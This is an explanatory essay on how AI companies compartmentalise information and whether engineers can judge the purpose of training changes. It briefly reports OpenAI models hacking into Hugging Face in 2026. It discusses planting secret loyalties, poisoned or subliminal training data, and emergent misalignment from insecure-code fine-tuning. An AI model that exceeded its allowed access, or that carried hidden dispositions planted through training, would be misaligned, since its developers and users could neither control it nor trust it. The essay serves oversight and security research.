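# Information compartmentalisation in AI development: can the people who make changes judge what the changes are for?

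## What does it mean to restrict information inside an AI company?

Information compartmentalisation means dividing an organisation's information into compartments and opening each one only to named people. Armed forces and intelligence services have long used it to limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away. AI companies have begun to use it to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

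A compartment keeps most employees from knowing what is in it. Some of those employees build the AI system. They edit the training text, the programs that score the model's answers, its standing instructions and the code that runs it. If nobody has told them what an edit is for, they may make a mistaken or malicious edit as readily as a sound one. It is hard to say how often this happens, or whether a company can prevent it and still keep its secrets, without first distinguishing the several things "she didn't know" can mean.

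### Compartments and need-to-know

Governments classify secrets by level, with "top secret" above "secret". Compartments add a separate restriction. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes compartmentalisation as a "nonhierarchical grouping of information" that controls access more finely than levels alone can. A person with the highest clearance may still lack access to a given compartment. Under the Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know* guidance, a clearance gives staff access to material at or below its level only if they need it for their work.

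That second condition is need-to-know, the rule that a person receives only the information that their own task requires. Under NIST's *need-to-know* entry, an authorised holder of the information decides whether someone else needs it. This is sensible for keeping secrets, but it means that an engineer who thinks she may be missing something has to persuade the holder that she needs it without being able to see what it is. The Marine Corps guidance also expects staff to limit their own requests, so a conscientious employee may never ask.

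To read someone in is to admit them formally to a compartment and tell them what it contains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect AI companies to have formal compartments from the third of their five grades of protection upwards. In their description, each compartment would have a codeword that doesn't reveal its subject. The company would keep a list of authorised people, and its access software would block everyone else. Those on the list would sign a non-disclosure agreement that names the codeword and its handling rules.

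The same report gives an invented example of need-to-know in practice. Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, wants to know how well another team's secret recipe for training models efficiently works with different mixes of data. Her manager asks that team's lead, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, but not the recipe itself. As far as Dr. Chen can tell, she can now do her job, but she can't check whether the summary leaves out something that would have changed her choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't pursue this problem because they are concerned with theft, and they discuss the integrity of systems only where it affects confidentiality.

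### What a person may know and what a person may do

Security engineers have a related principle called least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as the principle that a system should restrict users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. Least privilege limits what people can do in a system, whereas need-to-know limits what they know. For example, an engineer may have permission to write to the folder that holds next week's training data without knowing what the project is, while the scientist who leads the project may know everything about it but have no access to the folder.

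Open Measure's *Least Privilege Principle*, an online reference page, instead treats need-to-know as a special case of least privilege, applied to the confidentiality of data. This is reasonable for knowledge kept in files, since opening a file takes a permission, but much of what matters in AI research is not kept in files. Participants in the RAND workshop pointed out that some of the field's most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The reason for a change is usually also something a person could say in a sentence or two, so a company can set every permission correctly and the person making the change may still never hear the reason.

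### General Groves's rule

The best-known statement of need-to-know comes from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He held that a worker should learn "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history from the National Counterintelligence Center, shows that the practice began before Groves, with the civilian committee that oversaw uranium research from 1940 already requiring strict compartmentalisation. The Army then extended it from the laboratories to almost everything the project did. Under Army regulations, managers had to organise employees into small teams, each working on its own phase of the job and forbidden to inspect or discuss the work of others.

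The Army intended much of this secrecy to hide the purpose of the work as well as its technical details. Plant managers had instructions to split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no supplier could easily work out what the materials were for. Most workers did not know exactly what their facility made. Knowing the purpose was a separate level of access. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, top scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb, while construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and learned only what they needed for their tasks.

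Groves defended the rule on the grounds that it kept secrets and kept people's minds on their work. People tend to remember the rule's "nothing else" but forget that it also requires giving workers "everything" they need for their jobs, which is at least as demanding. How much they need depends on how their jobs are defined. An engineer whose job is only to copy a file to the right place needs the file and the location. If her job includes noticing that it is the wrong file, she also needs to know what the file is supposed to achieve. The rule doesn't specify how broadly to define her job, so whoever applies it has to decide.

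### How a language model is made, and where people can change it

An operator here is any person or AI agent that carries out a change to an AI system, such as an engineer, a data curator, an annotator who labels examples or a contractor. A change is any edit that can alter how a model behaves, and operators can make changes at every stage of a model's production.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's weights determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the training software runs the model over a vast body of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50 per cent and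 about 4.6 for 1 per cent. The software makes an enormous number of small adjustments to the weights to reduce the average penalty. During pretraining, an operator can change the mixture of text sources or a filter that removes unwanted pages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list such filtering decisions among the things that can materially affect performance.

A pretrained model continues text but isn't yet much of an assistant. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic to train it further on a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically user requests paired with the answers the company wants. The operator makes changes by adding, removing or rewriting examples.

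In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task without example answers to imitate, and a grader scores each attempt. Some graders are programs that run the model's code against tests. Others are models trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The software then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. An operator can edit the grader, for example to deduct a little for every hundred words. Over many rounds, the model's answers will then tend to get shorter, quite possibly including some that needed to be long.

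The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Editing it does not change the model's weights, so an operator can change a sentence, see the model behave differently within minutes, and undo the change just as easily. Removing the influence of training examples is harder, because it generally means going back to an earlier copy of the weights and training again.

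Deployment means putting a model into service. Someone chooses which version to run, for which customers, and with what tools and safety filters. The operator may only need to change one line in a configuration file to swap one version for another.

### Content, effect and purpose

An engineer at an AI company might receive a short instruction to add a data file to the next fine-tuning run. The file holds 2,000 invented conversations in which users ask about companies and the people who run them. In each one, the assistant summarises the public facts and politely declines to speculate about wrongdoing. The engineer has permission to add the file and can do it in ten minutes.

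She might know three things about this change. Its content is what the file contains, its effect is how the file changes the model's behaviour, and its purpose is the result that whoever ordered the change wants.

Even if the engineer reads all 2,000 conversations, she may not know how training on them will change the model. It might become more careful about accusing companies of fraud, as a reader would guess. It might also become reluctant to discuss any named person, or start to hedge about court judgments that are a matter of public record. Fine-tuning regularly affects responses to requests that resemble nothing in the examples, which is a large part of its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite results in which training on a mixture of tasks brought broad gains elsewhere. The outcome also depends on the other files in the run and on the reinforcement learning that comes after,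 which may strengthen the new habit or remove it. To find the effect, somebody has to train one copy of the model with the file and one without, then compare their answers to the same questions. Even then, the comparison covers only the questions they thought to ask. If the test results belong to another team's compartment, the engineer will not see them.

If she is then given the results, she can see that the model with the file declines to speculate about corporate misconduct far more often than the model without it, and that little else has changed. She now knows the file's content and roughly its effect, but not its purpose, because several purposes could have led to the same file and results. The company's lawyers may be worried about defamation claims. A large customer may have asked for a more cautious assistant. A researcher may want to find out whether a habit like this can be trained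 in and later detected, using a model that will never leave the laboratory. Or an executive may want users to stop hearing about an investigation into a firm in which he holds shares.

Other staff may also have only some of these kinds of knowledge. A tester who compares the two models knows the effect but may never have opened the file. A manager who attended the meeting with the lawyers knows the purpose and perhaps nothing else.

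Purpose matters for oversight because people need to know what a change is for to judge whether it is a mistake. Suppose the tests had shown the model refusing to discuss published court judgments. If the lawyers ordered the file, it has gone too far and someone should fix it, but if the executive ordered it, it is working as intended. An engineer who knows exactly what the file contains and how it affects the model still cannot tell which is the case. She might object to the behaviour whatever its purpose, and sometimes that is enough.

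### Why an operator may not know the purpose

Suppose, then, that the engineer does not know what the file is for. This can come about in three quite different ways.

Someone may have deliberately withheld the purpose from her. For example, the file may belong to a codeword project whose access list does not include her, and the colleague who sent the instruction may have signed an agreement not to explain it. People can also hide a purpose by giving a false one. The National Counterintelligence Center records that Manhattan Project officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product. An operator who has been told a false purpose is worse off than one who has been told nothing, because she does not know that there is anything to ask.

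The engineer may also not know the reason for the request because nobody passed it on. The researcher who made the file told her manager the reason, but the manager shortened the request, and the form has no field for one. No rule stops the engineer from finding out, and the researcher would happily explain if the engineer sent her one message.

Perhaps nobody at the company knows why a file is included. It may be on the list for the next run because it was on the list for the last one, and the person who put it there left two years ago. Or an automated search may have picked it out of thousands because it raised some score, in which case no person ever had a reason for choosing it. Employees can't learn the reason in either case by asking colleagues or getting access to restricted information. The company would have to remove the file, see what changes, and decide again whether it wants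 the result.

Information is compartmentalised only when someone deliberately withholds it. Engineers may also receive instructions without reasons because of poor communication or record-keeping, which occur even in companies with no secrets. An engineer sees the same unexplained instruction in all three cases. An accident in which an operator "was never told" something is therefore evidence against compartmentalisation only if someone had the information and a rule or decision kept it from her. Otherwise, removing the restrictions would not have helped.

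Over time, though, one of the three can lead to another. In a company where staff have learned not to ask, people may also stop explaining purposes that were never secret. And if only three people know a purpose, that knowledge is lost once they have all moved on, unless one of them wrote it down where a successor is allowed to read it.

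## How do AI companies divide up what their staff may know, and why?

AI companies withhold information from their own engineers mainly because they fear someone will steal it. This fear is well founded, and anyone who thinks engineers should know what their changes are for has to address it.

### What there is to steal

The obvious target is a model's weights. Someone who copies them can run the model at once, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out how companies might prevent this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, an earlier RAND report. They identified steps that companies could take right away, including giving fewer people access to the weights, running insider-threat programmes and having outsiders stage attacks. A company may not notice a theft because, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the framework, a skilled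 intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged. An intruder might also alter the weights instead of stealing them.

A stolen algorithmic insight can stay useful because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a better training method can serve for one generation of models after another. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind that stole every insight would need roughly an eighth of the computing power it needed before. It would still need chips, data and engineers good enough to use the insights, though a thief without them could sell the insights to someone who has them.

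Some techniques may also be dangerous if the wrong people learn them. Fine-tuning methods and ways of prompting a model take few resources to apply, so a small team that learned one could get better results from a model that anyone can download. If the technique made it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company. Other techniques, such as one that improves medical reasoning, may do more good the further they spread, so secrecy may not always benefit the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open whether spreading general improvements helps or harms society.

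### Why it helps to tell fewer people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, most of them security specialists, and those at their workshop consistently named human intelligence as the most serious threat. The term covers bribery, blackmail, and slower methods such as training an agent to be a strong candidate for a job at the company. It also covers elicitation, in which a friendly stranger at a conference might steer a researcher into explaining something she shouldn't, and she may not suspect anything. Staff who leave also take what they know with them. One of the report's examples is a 2025 US indictment of a man who worked for a large technology firm, allegedly uploaded its confidential technical information, and left to start a company.

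In 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum for OpenAI employees and gained access to internal secrets, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, which cites a New York Times report. The hacker was a private individual, not working for a government. When a forum is open to all employees, a thief who gets any one employee's access can read it.

A company can make a secret less likely to leak by telling fewer people. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that it leaks that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 people and about 5 per cent for 50. Now suppose the secret is a training method in four parts, and the company splits the 1,000 people into four groups of 250 that each know one part. The chance that at least one part leaks is still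 63 per cent, but the chance that all four leak is about 0.24 per cent.

The figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent, because a foreign intelligence service that wants the whole method will target all four groups. But it still has to find a way into each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same argument for their strictest level, where an attacker needs more resources as the number of compartments grows.

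Restriction should also leave fewer people able to tamper with a model. An employee who wants to give it a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group, needs some way to change its training, and the company has fewer people to watch if few can make such changes. This is mostly an argument for restricting permissions rather than knowledge, since an engineer who is allowed to add files to a training run can add a bad one whether or not she knows what the run is for. Ignorance does hinder a saboteur somewhat, because it is hard to design a poisoned file without knowing which model it will reach and what training comes afterwards. But an honest engineer needs much the same information to spot the poisoned file.

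### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its model weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops. The weights of a large model are also an enormous file, which is hard to steal with a hidden camera or through a quick conversation. An insight is harder to confine because the same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as something its inventors could explain in conversation, and a thief needs only one of these.

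Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 methods of attack, 38 of them taken from the earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve looking, listening or asking: approaches to former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over a person's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to pick up sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

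A company that can't keep an insight in one place can still limit how many people know it or can see it. Compartmentalisation is therefore the central principle for protecting insights, though it matters less for weights.

AI tools make the limits harder to enforce. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may complete one engineer's line with a technique from a project she has no access to. A company can keep restricted material away from its AI tools, but then the tools may not be able to do their job. One interviewee described this dilemma to Fortune (2026) as "kind of a Catch-22".

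### Five levels of protection

Each of the five insight security levels (ISLs) in the 2026 RAND report matches a class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. A company can choose different levels for different assets, for instance protecting its weights more strictly than its insights.

The RAND report describes what happens when Dr. Chen asks about the other team's training recipe at each of the five levels, and at a company with no protection.

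| Level | Attacker it should stop in most cases | How the company divides knowledge | What Dr. Chen gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | No divisions | The full recipe, with the analysis behind it, in a chat channel open to dozens of people |
| ISL1 | One person with some skill, several days and $1,000 | No divisions, but secure log-ins and central storage | The full recipe, which she reads in the other team's files |
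| ISL2 | One capable person, several weeks and $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, which managers apply | A summary from the other team's lead |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals, several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, which software enforces | A sanitised summary, through a logged channel |
| ISL4 | A hundred specialists, a year and $10 million, with state resources | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | A similar summary, after two people approve it, with a marker that identifies her copy |
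| ISL5 | A thousand specialists, several years and $1 billion, with state resources | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers | A similar summary, on a storage device that changes hands under a two-person rule |

Dr. Chen loses most of the content between the first level and the second, where she gets a summary instead of the recipe. After that, the changes are in how she asks and whom she can ask. At the second level, her manager can ask the other team's lead a follow-up question. At the third, a member of the other compartment, codenamed ALPINE, writes the summary, and Dr. Chen never opens an ALPINE document.

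By the fifth level, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are cleared to see metadata (such as who is asking whom) but not technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the answer and a security officer reviews it. The administrators can't tell whether the answer fits her question, and the security officer is presumably checking for secrets that should not be shared.

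Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge each arrangement by what an attacker would gain from breaking into Dr. Chen's account or her team's systems. The gain shrinks from the whole recipe to a summary of one aspect of it, which is a large improvement in security. They never describe a case in which the summary is wrong.

### What compartments require in practice

At the second level, need-to-know sharing depends on managers' habits, and anyone who wants to share sensitive research more widely has to justify it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suppose that most leading AI developers may already take the measures in the first two levels. But they also call need-to-know sharing a meaningful departure from the open culture of many organisations, so the typical AI company may not have reached the second level.

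The third level adds software that tracks what passes between compartments. Dr. Chen's summary sets off an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to her compartment before. Someone who requests material from several compartments will also stand out, which the report describes as an advantage because a spy collecting the pieces of a method would have to do exactly that. An engineer who wanted to find out what a series of odd changes added up to would have to do the same. The software would flag her too, and she would have to explain herself to the security team before she knew whether anything was wrong.

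Companies at this level also keep the parts of an insight separate until a computing job requires them together. The build system, which turns code into a working program, assembles the parts for that job, then deletes the result or restricts access to it. This leaves fewer complete copies to steal and fewer occasions for anyone to read the whole insight.

At the fourth level, someone with full control of one compartment's servers still can't decrypt another's data. The operating system marks every file derived from a secret one and blocks it from going anywhere unauthorised. The company also sets canary traps, which are slightly altered versions of a training recipe, a parameter setting or a document. If one leaks, the alteration helps to show who was responsible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't explain how staff can tell a deliberately altered setting from a mistaken one. An engineer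 who finds a number that looks slightly off therefore has an extra reason to leave it alone, since it may be a trap.

Other fourth-level measures would make tampering easier to catch. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. People in powerful roles have to take holidays and change posts from time to time, so that a stand-in sees what they have been doing. Security logs go to storage that nobody can overwrite. These measures are meant to stop thieves, but they should also work against saboteurs, and none requires an engineer to know less about her own task.

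At the fifth level, people in the top compartments work in only one compartment at a time and may have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving to another. They handle insights only in approved secure areas, and the company may require them to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule against working in two compartments particularly hampers AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rule also removes anyone who, by working on two projects, might have noticed that they conflicted.

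Each company decides where to draw the boundaries. The report's examples include separating new model designs from methods for processing training data, research prototypes from production systems, and existing capabilities from future research directions. The last separation could leave an engineer knowing everything about the change she is working on except what future work it prepares for.

Whether fear of theft is a good reason to withhold a purpose depends on the purpose. If a data file is there to make an assistant more careful about defamation, a rival who learned this would be no closer to training a better model, so fear of theft gives the company little reason to keep it from the engineer. The company has a stronger reason to keep quiet about a file of ordinary-looking maths problems meant to test a new way of teaching a model to check its own work, because the file's purpose may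 be the most valuable thing about it.

### What the experts disagreed about

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that protecting insights takes fairly elaborate compartmentalisation, and that insiders and foreign intelligence services are among the main dangers. They also broadly agreed on the first two levels, but disagreed about the expensive measures. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielded facilities and soundproofing were essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

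Measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture were highly controversial. Experts generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified those drawbacks in a particular company. According to the report, the third level is within the range of what defence contractors and other regulated firms already do. The fourth and fifth would probably completely change how a company works, and some of their measures might be impossible without government help.

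The drawbacks raised in this debate are slower development, harder collaboration, less flexible working and a worse culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not discuss whether compartments make it harder for an engineer to notice a dangerous change, or for a safety team to examine a model. This omission follows from their focus on theft and doesn't show that the problem is small. Their panel was also not well placed to raise it, since by their own count one participant had expertise in AI safety and one in AI research, against eight in security engineering or security leadership.

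They come closest to it with whistleblowing. From the second level upwards, they call for staff to be able to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This plainly covers reporting a colleague who copies files he shouldn't, but it may not cover reporting a suspicion that a change will make a model unsafe. An engineer would also need to know enough about the change to suspect this in the first place.

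### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI now develops internal projects under a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can access its information. The restrictions cover code, data and conversations between teams.

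One of the tented projects was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

At first, OpenAI's system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, and even senior staff were walled off from one another, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. They added that, over time, OpenAI was telling more people what they needed to know without telling them about other things.

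That sounds like an improvement for operators, who would otherwise work on a project without knowing what it was about, and it is closer to the original idea of need-to-know than an all-or-nothing tent. But a company can give every engineer exactly the information her task requires and still have nobody who sees how the work of several tents fits together. It is also unclear from these accounts when the people who tested o1 for safety were read in, which matters more for oversight than whether two engineering teams could talk to each other.

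Several outlets covered the story, but their accounts all rely on one Financial Times article and its anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another. The practices they describe resemble parts of the RAND scheme. Reading people in to named projects belongs to the third level, and the reported isolation of some systems from outside networks is more like the fourth. The press accounts aren't enough to place OpenAI at either level, because each includes many other measures that they don't mention.

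OpenAI's effort to tighten security began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a rival model in January 2025, according to the opening of the Financial Times article, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the output of another. DeepSeek has not commented on the accusation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

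Distillation of this sort requires only a product that answers questions, so keeping OpenAI's engineers from talking to one another would not have prevented it. Tents protect against an employee who takes a method to a competitor, or an intruder who gets hold of one person's account, and both are serious dangers. But DeepSeek's alleged distillation is poor evidence that tents are needed, even if it made OpenAI hurry.

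OpenAI has described its security in its own name, but in much broader terms, in a document about its partnerships with other countries. It promises continued investment against insider threats and mentions a "zero-trust architecture", in which the company's systems check every request for access, even from inside the network. One can conclude that OpenAI restricts what its staff can access, but this doesn't show what it tells engineers about the purpose of their work.

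### After the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment for two weeks, and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. A significant number of research workloads involving its new model Astra or cyber capabilities would also stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

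OpenAI also announced stricter controls for its more capable models. According to a news article that US Representative Ted Lieu's office posted online, these included isolated testing environments and "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" wherever Astra acts as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

All of these measures restrict what the models can do rather than what employees may tell one another, but they could still increase or reduce what staff know. Fewer people may be able to look into an isolated test environment. Universal monitoring could let whoever reads the alerts see across projects, which tenting prevents most staff from doing. The usefulness of that view will depend on whether those people also know what each project is supposed to do, because a log of an agent probing a network won't always show whether the agent is misbehaving or carrying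 out the test it was built for.

### How much outsiders can check

OpenAI's practice is a poor guide to how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Safe Superintelligence handle internal information. The companies have similar secrets to protect, but each can divide information among its staff differently, and a company that says little about its internal rules may have strict rules or hardly any.

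Outsiders learn how a company restricts information largely from what it announces and what its insiders leak. Companies want to seem secure, and they have a sound security reason to leave out the details. In the RAND scheme, even the key that links codewords to their subjects is secret. Staff who talk to journalists may know only their own project, and those annoyed by the restrictions have more reason to talk. According to GZERO Media, OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in but did not tell the public.

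For oversight, it would be useful to know how many people have access to more than one compartment, whether safety testers join a project before or after training, and how often engineers ask the reason for a change and don't get one. Even a reliable account of a company's locks and access lists would be less useful, because it would leave out much of what matters. A company could publish figures on all three without revealing any algorithmic insights.

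## Can people tell what a change is for by looking at it?

An engineer who hasn't been told what a change is for can still look at it and guess. Her guess is informative only if the parts she can see would differ between a harmful project and a harmless one. Probability theory gives a way to measure that difference, and experiments on language models and programmers give some idea of how often people can see it.

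### The odds of a harmful purpose

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds of a harmful purpose = prior odds × P(what is seen | harmful) / P(what is seen | harmless)

The prior odds are the odds that a change is harmful before the engineer looks at it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(what is seen | harmful) is the probability that she would see what she sees if the purpose were harmful. The likelihood ratio is that probability divided by the probability that she would see the same thing if the purpose were harmless. If an instruction to skip the usual tests comes with 30 per cent of harmful changes and 3 per cent of harmless ones, the ratio is 10, so an engineer who receives that instruction should multiply her prior odds by 10.

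If both purposes would produce the same work order, the ratio is 1 and an engineer can't tell them apart by inspecting the order. The engineer with the file of conversations about companies was in this position, because worried lawyers or a self-interested executive could have sent her the same file with the same instruction. Rereading the file or handing it to a more experienced colleague would not change the odds. She needs a fact that differs between the two cases, such as who asked for the file, and the file usually doesn't contain it.

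A ratio of 1 leaves her prior odds unchanged. Most changes at most companies are presumably harmless, so she will usually be right to carry on, but she will also carry on when the change is one of the rare harmful ones.

### Three clues in three places

Suppose the prior odds of a project being harmful are 1 to 10,000, and the company opens an inquiry once the chance of harm reaches 1 per cent. Three operators work on one project, and each sees a single clue that is ten times as likely to appear in a harmful project as in a harmless one. One is told to skip tests, another finds a data file with no recorded source, and a third notices that someone has removed the project from the usual review calendar.

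Each operator's odds rise to 10 to 10,000, a chance of about 0.1 per cent. That is a tenth of the company's threshold, so each operator stays silent, and is right to do so given what they know. For a reviewer who sees all three clues, the ratios multiply to 1,000, which raises her odds to 1,000 to 10,000. That is a chance of about 9 per cent, far above the threshold. A reviewer who sees only two of the clues reaches 0.99 per cent, just below it.

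The company could tell operators to report every clue, but it would then have to investigate many harmless projects. Suppose each clue turns up in half of harmful projects and in 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 harmless projects, about 1,400 would show at least one of the three clues, and only one or two would show all three. A reviewer who waits for all three would therefore raise very few false alarms, but she would miss seven in eight harmful projects.

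The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make the others more likely among harmless projects or among harmful ones. Real clues often aren't independent. A harmless project may skip its tests, neglect its paperwork and drop out of the review calendar simply because it is running late. If the three always occur together, they count as one clue, and the reviewer's 9 per cent falls back to 0.1 per cent. To judge whether the clues are independent, she has to know something about how projects at the company normally go wrong.

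### When no single piece is suspicious

In a harder case, no operator's edit contains any clue to its purpose. Suppose one engineer edits a grader so that it deducts points for long answers, and another rewrites training examples so that safety warnings come at the end of an answer instead of the beginning. Each edit is sensible on its own, but together they may teach the model to leave the warnings out, because the end of an answer is easy to cut.

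This would most likely be an accident, but the company may want to know whether someone meant it. Suppose one in ten harmless projects includes the grader edit and one in ten includes the moved warnings, independently, so one in a hundred includes both. Suppose also that one in ten projects intended to remove the warnings uses both edits, and the rest use neither. Each engineer sees only one edit, which is equally common in harmful and harmless projects, so her ratio is 1. The two edits together are ten times as common in harmful projects, so someone who sees both has a ratio of 10.

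In the three-clue example, the company could have solved its problem by collecting people's worries, however slight. That won't work here, because neither engineer is worried. Somebody has to look at both edits and understand grading and training data well enough to see how they interact. The same is true if the combination is a mistake, so an honest company has as much reason as a suspicious one to have somebody check both edits.

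### Numbers that carry a preference

The engineers in these examples could at least understand the piece of work in front of them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect in which a reader can examine every line of a data file and find no trace of what training on it will do to a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) summarises the standard experiment. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

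The trait need not be so innocent. Hu and colleagues note that other researchers have transmitted misaligned behaviour and altered attitudes to political figures.

How much the student model picks up depends heavily on how the engineers train it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train student models on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all the student's weights, it named the cat 3 per cent of the time. When they froze the weights and trained only a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter, it named the cat 87 per cent of the time. An operator who adds a file of such numbers to a training run may not know which method another team will use, and she couldn't work it out from the numbers.

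Whether the effect shows up also depends on how people test for it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At one adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 13 per cent with no system prompt, and 0.9 per cent with a prompt that called it Qwen, the model's real name. A tester who used the Qwen prompt would have passed the model. The wording of the questions also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal in one-word answers but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story.

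Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of training with adapters. They found that it was strongest at medium adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. When they adjusted the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, separately for every adapter size, the effect fell steadily as adapters got bigger. It also appeared when they trained all the weights on far more data. But both groups agree that training all the weights on ordinary amounts of data transmits little or nothing. Feng and colleagues add that the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. AI companies do train models on text that other models wrote, so the conditions aren't unusual, but these experiments can't show how often a company would produce the effect by accident.

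### Getting the preference back out

The numbers contain evidence of the teacher's instruction. Hu and colleagues prove that, in theory, the instruction that best predicts such a dataset is the one that produced it. They score each candidate instruction with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. The average penalty equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's behaviour under the candidate instruction differs from its behaviour under the true one. That measure is zero for the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive for every other.

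In their experiments, which used four different animals, the average penalty was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the true one. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical token is about 1.12 times as probable with the true instruction as with none. One token is therefore weak evidence, but over a hundred tokens the ratio compounds to about 80,000. That is overwhelming evidence for someone who can run the original model and thinks to test "loves cats", but reading the numbers alone gives almost no evidence.

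Somebody looking at the data would not normally know to test for cats, and finding the instruction from scratch is harder. Hu and colleagues gave examples of the data to GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial language model, had it propose instructions over many rounds, and told it how well each one scored. In 20 attempts, it never named the right animal. One of its suggestions was that the teacher was a strict solver of number puzzles, which is also what most people would say.

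The researchers' own method, SALVE, succeeded in 18 of 20 cases. It keeps the original model fixed and trains a string of numbers, used in place of a system prompt, to make the data as predictable as possible. The same model then describes that string in words, and SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had instilled the preference by altering the teacher model's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. It also found preferences in datasets that had no effect on the student model, so a positive result is stronger evidence of where the data came from than of how they will affect a student.

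To use SALVE, a company needs someone with access to both the data file and the model that may have produced it. If the company keeps its weights and its training data in separate compartments, perhaps nobody has both. A note attached to the file could provide the same information with much less work. If it stated that a model instructed to love cats had written the file, the curator would know more than she could learn from reading all 25,800 sequences.

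### The same code for a different reason

In other experiments the harmful content is visible, but its effect still depends on the reason given with it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

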